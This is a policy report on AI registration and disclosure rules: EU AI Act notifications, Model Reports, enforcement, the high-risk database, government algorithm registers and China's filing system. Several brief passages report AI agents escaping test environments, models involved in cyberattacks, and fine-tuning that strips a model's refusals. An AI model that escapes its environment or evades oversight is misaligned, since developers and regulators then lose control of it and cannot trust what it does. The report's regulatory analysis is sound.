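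When it submits its notice, a developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission then decides whether the evidence is good enough, as EY (2025) explains. The Act doesn't suspend the developer's duties while the Commission decides.

This argument may be getting easier to make, because the threshold is fixed while the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.02 × 10^25 operations in 2026 is unlikely to match the best ones available. But if the Commission accepted the argument often, it would in effect be raising the threshold one model at a time. It can also change the threshold openly, and is expected to do so as algorithms and hardware improve, according to a recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI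 Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for that year, but the Commission doesn't appear to have changed the figure yet.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission says that how independently a model acts and which tools it can use may also be decisive.

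DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, shows why this power might be needed. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. Yet its developer reported results close to those of the leading American models at the time.

Developers below the compute threshold can't easily predict whether the Commission will designate their models. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had given low priority to new rules on the criteria for designation. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it. That seems fair to Annex XIII, which lists criteria but not how much each one counts, though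 less fair to the compute threshold, which gives most large developers a clear answer. A developer whose model the Commission designates can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must offer new reasons.

### The list of models with systemic risk

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. The Act sets no deadline for the first version, and as of early December 2026 the Commission does not appear to have published one. One legal website claims that a list of three models came out in May, but no official source seems to confirm this.

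The EU's list would be the closest thing in Western law to a public registry of the most capable models. It must name models, whereas New York will publish only the names of developers. The Act doesn't require any other fields, so the list might not include a model's size or test results. The Commission might also need to leave out models that a developer has reported to it but not yet announced.

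Without the list, other companies can't be sure which rules apply to them. A firm that heavily modifies a downloaded model has much greater duties if the original has systemic risk. A bank choosing a supplier might also want to know whether the supplier has to test for dangerous capabilities. For now, companies must estimate the model's training compute or ask the developer.

The Commission publishes the names of companies that have signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the model rules. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). This is a poor substitute for a list of models because it omits companies that refused to sign, such as Meta, whose Llama 3.1 took about four times as much compute as the EU's threshold.

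### Who reads what

| Information | Who provides it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | The Commission |
| Technical documentation | All providers, with an open-source exemption | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for companies that build on the model | All providers, with an open-source exemption | Those companies |
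| Summary of training content | All providers | Anyone |
| Safety and Security Model Report | Signatories of the Code's safety chapter, for models with systemic risk | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where needed |
| Serious incident report | Providers of models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

The technical documentation covers much of what McKernon and colleagues propose that developers file. Annex XI requires providers to document the model's design and the main choices behind it, its number of parameters, its training compute, training time and energy use, and the sources of its training data. For a model with systemic risk, the provider adds its evaluation methods, their results and a description of any red-team tests. The documents normally stay with the provider until an official asks for them, so the EU has a right to most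 of the information a detailed registry would contain but does not keep such a registry.

A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. The representative gives the AI Office a legal contact, which is one of the basic benefits of registration.

Companies that build on a model receive a shorter set of documents under Annex XII. A bank planning to build a customer-service program on a model would learn what the model is meant to do, how to connect it to other software, how much text it can handle at once, how many parameters it has and something about its training data. The provider may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII leaves out training compute and safety test results, so the bank could use the documents to help build a working product but wouldn't learn much from them about catastrophic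 risk.

The bank can complain to the AI Office if it thinks a provider has broken the rules. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* suggests that a well-supported complaint could lead to an inquiry. Customers therefore have a part in enforcement, as in Hadfield's scheme, but the bank faces no fine under the model rules for using a model whose developer hasn't notified the Commission.

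### The public summary of training content

The public summary must follow a template from the AI Office, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. A provider names the large public datasets it used and describes data it licensed, collected from users or generated with other models. For text and images gathered from the web, it identifies its crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The provider also describes how it respected copyright owners' opt-out requests and how it removed illegal material.

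Suppose a photographer wants to know whether a developer trained on her work. If her website is among the listed domains, she learns that the developer copied something from it, but not which photographs. If her site is too small to make the list, she can't tell from the summary whether the developer used it. If the developer copied her pictures from a large photo-sharing site, the summary would name only that site.

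Providers filling in the template give the amount of training data only in broad ranges. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so the amount of training text for two models in that range could differ by a factor of 10,000. An outsider couldn't use these ranges to estimate training compute or check whether a provider should have notified the Commission.

In July 2025 a coalition of organisations representing authors, musicians and other copyright owners called the Commission's new measures, including the template, a missed opportunity. Its members wanted enough detail to find out whether a developer had used their work. The Commission replies that the Act asks for a summary that is broad in scope but not technically detailed. A complete list of works could contain billions of entries and would show competitors how a developer had assembled its data.

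That is a good reason not to publish every item, but it doesn't justify hiding whether a particular site is included. With a search tool, the photographer could get an answer without seeing the full list. The AI Office could also compare a summary with the confidential technical documentation, although under a recital it should not check the training data work by work for copyright compliance.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

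The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and the Code of Practice adds a Model Report. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. A signatory gives the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model, or up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim version immediately.

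The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It describes the evaluations, with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and includes any reports from outside evaluators. An official could use this material to check whether a reassuring result came from a hard test or an easy one. Readers of Californian transparency reports often see only the developer's conclusion.

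Signatories must send the report unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. American companies would presumably rely on this exception for results from the US government's classified testing. Signatories must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, because new tools or ways of using a model can change its risks after release.

The public may see much less. A signatory publishes a summary only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove commercially sensitive material and details that would weaken its safeguards. A model that is as safe as one the company has already assessed may not need a public summary. California requires large developers to publish a transparency report for each model, so Europeans may learn more about a model from that report than from anything the EU requires.

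Companies that don't sign the code of practice must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The guidelines warn that these companies may receive more requests for information, which gives them a reason to prepare something like a Model Report.

### Open-source and modified models

A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare technical documentation or information for other companies. It must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Much of the documentation would repeat what is already public, though the weights don't show how much compute the developer used or where its data came from.

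Under the guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence bars commercial use or requires very large companies to get special permission, or if users have to pay for it. Providers that qualify must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training summary. Models with systemic risk can't qualify, so a developer that gives away a model above the threshold has the same duties as one that sells it.

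This last limit is sensible, since nobody can recall a downloaded model. It also makes designating a smaller open model unusually consequential, because the provider would then need both the ordinary documentation and the safety measures.

Under the one-third rule for modified models, a company that altered Llama 3.1 would become a provider if its changes used more than about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A start-up that refines the model with 10^22 operations would use less than a thousandth of that. If the start-up can't find out how much compute the original training used, the guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the threshold for the original model's category, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk or 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

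A company whose changes to an ordinary model exceed the compute threshold has to document only those changes. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must notify the Commission and take on all the duties for such models. The threshold spares thousands of small firms from filing, but compute is a poor measure of what a modification does. A round of training that uses little compute can remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous tasks. The original developer may then have assessed a safer model than the one people are using, and nobody has a duty to assess the altered copy.

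### Confidentiality under Article 78

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, legal proceedings, and public and national security. Officials may ask only for data they strictly need, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that guarantees adequate protection.

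California and New York exempt whole categories of report from their public-records laws, but Article 78 doesn't clearly do the same in the EU. Anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under a separate regulation on public access. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A journalist could therefore argue for the release of a Model Report, but would probably lose. European courts have let the Commission presume that some kinds of investigation file are confidential, and they might do the same for Model Reports.

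Article 78 partly addresses the developers' complaint about trade secrets by limiting what officials can ask for and how they can use it. It can't guarantee that nobody will steal the files. The AI Office reduces that risk by leaving most technical documentation with the companies, but it will still collect valuable, unredacted Model Reports.

Developers have also complained about legal uncertainty and paperwork. Meta said the Code went beyond the Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year delay to major parts of the law. Lawmakers later postponed the rules for high-risk systems but kept the schedule for general-purpose models. The AI Office has published answers to companies' questions about the definitions and thresholds, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under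 AI Act*.

The objection that the paperwork costs too much is weak for a company that spends tens of millions of euros on a single model. It is stronger for a small company whose model took just over 10^23 operations to train, because preparing the documentation and summary could add noticeably to the roughly $70,000 cost of renting chips.

### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year, the Commission mostly held informal talks with providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

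Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that officials asked some of the most advanced developers how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model after release. Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. Mondaq reports that these requests went to companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor joined the informal talks. A year after developers were first required to publish these summaries, many had published only thin ones or none, and the Commission was still trying to obtain them.

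The Commission at first refused to name the recipients of its information requests or their countries, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026). By October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* had identified two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", and accounts differ on what happens to a company that ignores one. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before it could impose a fine. Mondaq suggests that ignoring a request can itself lead to a fine. Either way, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of California's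 SB 53. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order changes to it or restrict its availability in the EU.

The summer's escapes from test environments were a harder case for the Commission than missing summaries. The Code requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack involving their model, within five days of learning that the model was involved. The breach doesn't have to injure anyone, so the rule covers attacks like the one on Hugging Face much better than the American state laws do. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

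Even so, Virkkunen said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November it sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which took place in Europe and which models caused them. Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A shorter reporting deadline wouldn't help in those cases because, as in California, it runs only from when the company discovers the incident.

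Officials could look for problems themselves, but few people are available to do it. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Across the whole office, 40 people work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, the panel of 60 experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, nonetheless reported criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November Virkkunen described formal investigations as a possible next step. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced one or fined any model provider under the Act.

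## Public databases: the EU's high-risk systems and government algorithms

The EU's AI Act also requires a public database, which covers AI systems based on their use, regardless of the size of the model behind them. A small program that ranks job applicants belongs in it, but the most powerful chatbot on the market belongs there only if a company offers it for a purpose that the Act treats as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists those purposes in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as welfare benefits and credit scoring), law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts and elections.

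The EU database isn't running yet. The Commission expected to open it in the second half of 2027, according to *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026). For now, the best evidence on how public registers perform comes from the lists some governments keep of their own algorithms, and many of those lists have been badly incomplete.

### Who has to register

Article 49, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires three groups to register. A provider of a listed high-risk system must register itself and the system before putting the system on the market or into service. A provider whose system falls in a listed area but qualifies for an exemption must also register. Public bodies that use a listed system must register themselves, find the provider's entry and record their use of the system.

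Private users don't have to register. A recital on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71* page lets them do so voluntarily, but most seem to have little reason to.

Suppose an employer uses one program to rank job applicants, and a welfare office uses another to decide who is eligible for a benefit. The database should contain an entry for each program. A benefit claimant could also find out that her welfare office uses the program and read a summary of how it might affect people's rights. A rejected job applicant could learn from the database only that the ranking program exists and who sells it, not whether the employer uses it.

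Article 49 requires registration only for systems listed in Annex III, so the database also leaves out AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device.

| Who files | Main contents of the entry | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a listed high-risk system | Contact details, product name, purpose, data used and operating logic, market status, countries, any outside certificate, declaration that it meets the Act's requirements, instructions for use | Anyone |
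| Provider claiming an exemption | Contact details, product name, purpose, the exemption it relies on, market status | Anyone |
| Public body using a listed system | Contact details, link to the provider's entry, summaries of its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and, where required, data protection | Anyone |
| Any of these, for law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control | A shorter version of the same entry | The Commission and designated national authorities |
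| Provider testing a listed system in real conditions before release | Identification number, names of those involved, description of the system, summary of the test plan, whether the test has stopped | The Commission and market surveillance authorities, unless the provider agrees to publication |
| Provider of a high-risk system for critical infrastructure | Not specified in Article 49 | Not specified in Article 49 |

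### What a public entry tells the reader

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the public entries must be easy to navigate and machine-readable. The recital adds that people should be able to access them for free and search them by keyword. A researcher could therefore download the whole public section and count, for example, how many companies sell exam-marking software in Poland, which California's scattered safety documents don't allow.

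The entries are also more useful than New York's list of developers to someone who wants to complain, for example about harm from a hiring program, because they include the provider's address and contact details.

The field most likely to contain safety information is the instructions for use. Another article of the Act requires these instructions to describe how accurate the system is, the circumstances that could make it dangerous, and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. A trade union could use them to find out whether a ranking program works less well for older applicants, if the company tested for this and described the results clearly. A reader still wouldn't see the full technical documentation.

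The database has no field for the general-purpose model on which a system runs, so its entries can't be linked to the AI Office's work on models. If the Commission restricted a model because it was dangerous, officials couldn't search the database for the hiring, lending and exam-marking programs built on it. They would have to ask the model's provider for its customers, or hope that the companies selling those programs had mentioned the model voluntarily. Adding a field for the model would fix this, and companies could fill it in with little effort.

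### The closed section

The public can't see the entries for systems used by police, migration, asylum and border authorities, though these include some of the systems with the most serious consequences for individuals. Only the Commission and certain national authorities, usually data protection regulators, can read them.

The closed entries also contain less information. Providers of high-risk systems file seven fields instead of 13, leaving out the description of the system's data and operating logic, details of any certificate, the declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements, and the instructions for use. A police force that uses a system gives its contact details and a link to the provider's entry, but not the summaries of its impact assessments. If a provider claims an exemption for a police tool, the closed entry doesn't show which one.

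Leaving out the operating logic has a security justification. If thieves copied a description of how a border system selects travellers for questioning, smugglers could use it to avoid selection. The name of an exemption seems less likely to help a criminal, and a regulator looking for false claims would want that field most. Regulators can get the missing information on request, but they have to suspect a problem first.

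Biometric systems go into the closed section only when they serve law enforcement, migration, asylum or border control, so a shop's high-risk biometric system would get a public entry. Entries for systems that help judges research the law are also public, but entries for systems that police use to judge the reliability of evidence are not. Because asylum entries are closed, an asylum seeker can't use the database to find out whether software helped assess her application. Another part of the Act may require the authority to tell her directly, which would help her more than a searchable database, but it wouldn't help a journalist find out which countries use such software.

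### Separate registers for critical infrastructure

Providers register high-risk systems for critical infrastructure at national level, not in the EU database. These systems are safety components used to run road traffic, important digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the database tells providers to contact their national authorities.

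Article 49 doesn't specify what the national entries must contain or whether the public may read them, so countries could make quite different choices. A company selling the same control system for power grids in ten countries might have to fill in ten different forms, and an official in one country might not be able to see that another country had registered a system with a known fault.

The exception for infrastructure applies to high-risk systems, but the paragraph on exempted systems contains no such exception. Read literally, a program that sorts maintenance reports for an electricity company would need an entry in the public EU database, while a program that controls the grid would appear only in a national one. This looks like a drafting accident, though a legislator could defend it on the grounds that the sorting program is less useful to an attacker.

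### The attempt to drop exempted systems

Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed area isn't high-risk if it doesn't pose a significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption doesn't cover systems that profile individuals. Providers assess their own systems, and they have a financial reason to conclude that the exemption applies.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. KIBV, a German association of AI companies, had campaigned for this change (KIBV, 2026). According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*, industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators objected that it could create an enforcement loophole.

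The Commission has a reasonable case, because registering a system that really is low-risk helps neither its provider nor anyone else. But the duty to register also covers systems whose providers wrongly claim the exemption. Without that duty, regulators would have to discover a misclassified hiring program on their own before they could question its classification.

Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council restored the duty. The final regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

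The compromise removed two of the nine fields, so providers no longer have to summarise why their system qualifies for the exemption or list the countries where they offer it. For example, if a company sells a program that sorts job applications by language, its entry will show that it relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but not why it thinks the program qualifies. If the program also scores the applicants' writing, a rival or a former customer might notice that the stated purpose is incomplete and complain. Someone who has never seen the program would have very little basis for a complaint. A works council in Hungary couldn't tell from the entry whether the company sells the program there.

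The provider must still write down its assessment before release, and national authorities can ask for it. Under the Omnibus, however, the public sees only the provider's claim and not the reasoning behind it. Since the provider has to do the assessment anyway, the change saves it only a short paragraph of writing, but it also spares it outside criticism of that reasoning.

The penalties for failing to register are also weaker for exempted systems. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can face the same maximum fine as a company that breaks the model rules. The Act's list of offences with that maximum doesn't clearly include failing to register an exempted system, so the penalty would depend on each country's own rules. A company unsure of its exemption might decide that staying out of the database is safer.

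### When registration begins

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The 2028 date hardly affects the database, which doesn't cover those products.

It is less clear whether the Omnibus postponed registration. The Omnibus changed the starting dates for the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 49, which requires registration, is in the fifth. As Henning noted, this could mean that companies have had to register since 2 August 2026, although the database doesn't exist.

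The duty to register probably begins in December 2027. The postponement covers the first section, which sets out which systems are high-risk, and the third, which contains the articles requiring providers and public bodies to comply with the registration rules. The amended Article 111 also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date, unless their design later changes significantly. It would make little sense to require a company to register a system in autumn 2026 if the Act doesn't otherwise apply to the company for that system. The European Commission also gives December 2027 as the starting date for obligations on Annex III systems and mentions no separate date for registration. The argument is a little weaker for systems exempted from high-risk status, because Article 111 covers only high-risk ones.

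Article 111 will also leave a lasting gap in the database. In *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Soares (2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as saying that hiring software, for example, might stay outside the Act indefinitely if a company puts it on the market before 2 December 2027. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that this gives companies a reason to release their riskiest systems early, since those have the most obligations.

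Systems intended for public authorities, including old ones, must comply by 2 August 2030, so public-sector entries should become fairly complete around then. Private-sector entries could lack older programs for as long as companies keep selling them unchanged, so a missing entry for a hiring program will not prove that its provider broke the law.

### What governments have published about their own algorithms

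New York City, Amsterdam, Helsinki, the Netherlands and the UK have all listed algorithms that public bodies use. These lists are a useful test of open registration because governments write them and have fewer trade secrets to protect than AI companies do.

In 2019 Mayor Bill de Blasio ordered New York City agencies to report the tools they used to make or support decisions about the public. The first list, for 2020, had fewer than 20 tools, though the city government had about 300,000 employees. A 2022 city law made annual reporting compulsory, but an agency can't file a complete list unless it keeps a reliable inventory. In 2023 the State Comptroller's auditors concluded that the city still had no effective framework for governing AI and that agencies had developed their own incomplete approaches.

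Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers in September 2020 with only a handful of entries each, but these were detailed. Amsterdam's covered automated parking checks, reports of problems in public spaces, and a system for finding illegal holiday rentals, and they explained the data and human supervision behind each one. Several of Helsinki's were chatbots. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) criticised the registers for showing mostly uncontroversial tools and omitting the most harmful uses, in policing and welfare. A register that carefully describes chatbots but omits the system that flags people for fraud investigations can mislead readers about how a city uses AI.

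The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022, after a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The register began with roughly 100 entries and had grown to around 1,000 by 2025.

The year before, the Netherlands Court of Audit had asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433, but only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the public register. Some of the 433 were experiments, so the share of working systems left out may have been smaller. The register could have hundreds of entries and still lack most of the central government's AI because it also includes simple algorithms and entries from local government.

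The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template for describing tools that influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. It was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would be mandatory for central departments. That November, The Guardian found only nine records, none filed by a department since the announcement. Another 14 followed in December. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 in January 2025 and considered progress too slow.

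In 2023 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, published its own register of more than 40 automated tools in British government, when the official register listed about six. It had to compile the entries from freedom-of-information requests, news reports and official documents. The two registers used different definitions, but the gap is too large for that to explain much of it.

### Who reads the registers

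There is much less evidence about readers than about missing entries. Before the UK introduced its standard, the research firm BritainThinks discussed with members of the public what it should contain. Participants wanted the information to be available, but many expected experts and journalists to examine the details for them. The government therefore divided the record into two parts, a short plain description for everyone and a longer technical one for specialists.

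That fits how people have used these registers since. Journalists, auditors, members of parliament and charities have read them closely, often to find what was missing. A register can be worthwhile with few readers if one of them is a lawyer who represents hundreds of benefit claimants. But it must have entries on the systems those readers care about, and a page count wouldn't show whether it does.

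If few ordinary people visit a register, telling people directly when an algorithm affects them is a better response than closing the register. A claimant is unlikely to search a database for a system she has never heard of.

### Publicity or missing enforcement

Officials may leave a system out of a public register because they fear criticism or lawsuits, or because filing takes time and departments face no consequences for not filing. A confidential register would be more complete if fear of publicity explains the missing entries, but if weak enforcement explains them, it would be just as incomplete and nobody outside would know.

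The Dutch audit can't separate the two explanations. Organisations told the auditors about hundreds of systems they hadn't published, but the auditors' request was both more private and more forceful than the register. The auditors had legal powers and asked each organisation directly, while no statute required an entry in the register.

The UK's experience is better evidence for the second. Its total rose from nine records to 33 in about two months, probably because the press and Parliament had begun to ask about the missing ones. Publicity can't explain the rise, since the records were public throughout. Some departments had likely been preparing records for months, so the pressure may only have hurried them. Even so, departments had filed nothing while the rule was mandatory in name but, as Pi and colleagues point out, carried no formal consequence.

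Publicity probably affects which systems get an entry. That would explain why Amsterdam and Helsinki began with parking checks and chatbots, although a city testing a new template might also start with simple cases. Lack of enforcement seems to account for most of the gaps in these registers, while fear of publicity seems to partly explain why harmless tools are overrepresented.

The EU database should do better than its predecessors because it has legal force. Providers face fines, and the Act forbids public bodies to use a high-risk system that they find is missing from the database. This is a version of Hadfield's proposed buyer checks, limited to government customers. If a company sells only to private employers, its compliance will depend on how actively national regulators look for missing entries.

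Fines will apply to the closed section, but outsiders will not be able to read its entries. No charity will be able to compare the entries on police systems with its own list and ask why some are missing. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing the number of closed entries for each country and type of use. These counts would not identify any system, but they would show, for instance, if a country with well-known police software had registered none.

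## Filing with the authorities in China, South Korea and Vietnam

China has required companies to file details of some algorithms since March 2022, more than five years before the EU's database is due to open. The requirement first applied to the recommendation systems behind news feeds and shopping apps, and now also covers chatbots, image generators and AI built into phones. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, runs two filing procedures, one for algorithms and a much stricter one for generative AI services. Its local offices also register applications that run on a model already filed.

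South Korea and Vietnam brought in their own AI laws in early 2026. South Korea's law uses a compute threshold, while Vietnam's has companies classify their systems by risk.

### A trigger based on influence

The *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022) created China's first filing duty. The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities", and the later rules on generated content use the same test. A 2018 regulation on security assessments lists forums, chat groups, short videos and live streams among its examples of such services. The test is broad enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

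The duty to file doesn't depend on the amount of compute. A start-up that adapts a small model to answer the public's legal questions probably has to file, but a laboratory that trains a far larger model for its own researchers doesn't. The rules on generative AI exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

This trigger suits a government concerned with what its citizens read and whether they might organise. Convergence Analysis concluded that China's register was primarily a tool for aligning algorithms with the Communist Party's political and social agenda. The trigger is less suited to the dangers that concern California and the EU, because a model can help someone make a weapon, or escape its developer's control, without having a public audience.

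### Filing an algorithm

Under the 2022 rules, a provider has 10 working days after launching a service to file its name, the form of the service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to publish. The authorities then have 30 working days to respond. A video app's recommendation algorithm could therefore run for about eight weeks before receiving a filing number.

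Officials must grant the filing if the materials are complete, and the rules mention no other ground for refusal. The provider then displays the filing number on its website or app, with a link to the published entry. It has 10 working days to report any change in the filed information, and 20 to cancel the filing if it closes the service.

The Guangzhou city government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, says a company must register its own details and wait for officials to approve them before it can file an algorithm. The company must also sign a pledge and describe how it meets its responsibility for the algorithm's security.

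A company that doesn't file gets a warning and a deadline. If it still refuses, or the case is serious, officials can suspend updates to the service and impose a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine is trivial for a large platform, so the suspension is the more serious penalty. Officials can also cancel a filing that a company obtained with false information.

In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (AI-generated or altered text, voices, images and video) extended the filing duty to the companies behind the technology. If a photo app rents a face-swapping model, the app's operator and the model's supplier must both file, as the law firm Han Kun (2023) explains. The regulator put these filings into an existing category of its algorithm filing system instead of building another register. By June 2023 it had published a list of 41 entries, half of them from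 companies tied to large groups such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to TechNode's *China's cyberspace administration launches register for AI services* (2023).

### Filing a generative AI service

The rules for chatbots and other generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services that meet the influence test to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. It doesn't mention a second filing or any test by officials, but Guangzhou's guide cites it as the basis for a separate procedure, usually called "large model filing", that is far more demanding than the algorithm filing.

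A company first asks the provincial office of the CAC for a form. It then assesses its own service and submits the form with a security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also describes the algorithm, the training data and its content moderation system.

The company also gives officials two test accounts for the model, one with its added moderation switched on and one without it. If a forbidden request is refused only on the first account, officials know that the added moderation caused the refusal and that the model itself would have answered.

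The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company must correct its materials or adjust what the model can do, then apply again. If it passes, the application goes to the national regulator, which reviews the documents and the technology again. A company that fails this second review must restart the process. The company receives a filing number only after passing both reviews.

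This process gives officials much more information about a model than the filings in California or New York, where nobody in government tries the model before release. For the subjects the tests cover, it also avoids a problem with the McKernon proposal, under which a developer reports only the tests it chose to run.

A Chinese national standard in force since 1 November 2025 describes what a company should test. The standard is meant to support filing and registration, according to the translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 types of risk in training data and generated content, and at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs must contain none of them.

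The standard also covers the sources of training data. Before collecting data from a website, for example, a company should check a random sample, and it may not use the site if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". It must check again after collection. A model should refuse questions that are obviously extreme or clearly meant to draw out forbidden content, but it must answer all others. In principle, this means a company can't meet the standard by making its model refuse every question about politics.

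The T in GB/T 45654 marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory. A company that needs a filing number still has little reason to ignore it, though CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts in such a competitive industry. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu were among the many organisations that helped draft it.

### Applications that use a filed model

If a travel company's public chatbot directly calls a model that DeepSeek has already filed, through an API or in some other way, the company can register the chatbot with the local office of the CAC and doesn't have to submit a security assessment report. According to Guangzhou's guide, it still submits documents such as its user agreement, blocked keywords and test questions. It then receives a "launch number", which is different from a filing number.

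The rule about *directly* calling the model probably excludes a company that downloads a model and retrains it, so that company would need the full filing however little compute it used. This is stricter than the EU's one-third rule, but it makes sense for a regulator concerned with outputs, because retraining can undo the restrictions that officials tested.

Registration also gives customers a reason to choose a filed model, because they avoid an assessment and a national review. Hadfield wants to encourage the same choice by fining businesses that use unregistered models.

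An application must then display the name of the model it uses and the relevant number, in a prominent place or on its product page, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The EU's database does not link applications to models in this way. Officials could use the link to trace public applications built on a faulty model, if their owners had registered them and kept the notices up to date.

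### What the lists show

| Date | Generative AI services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
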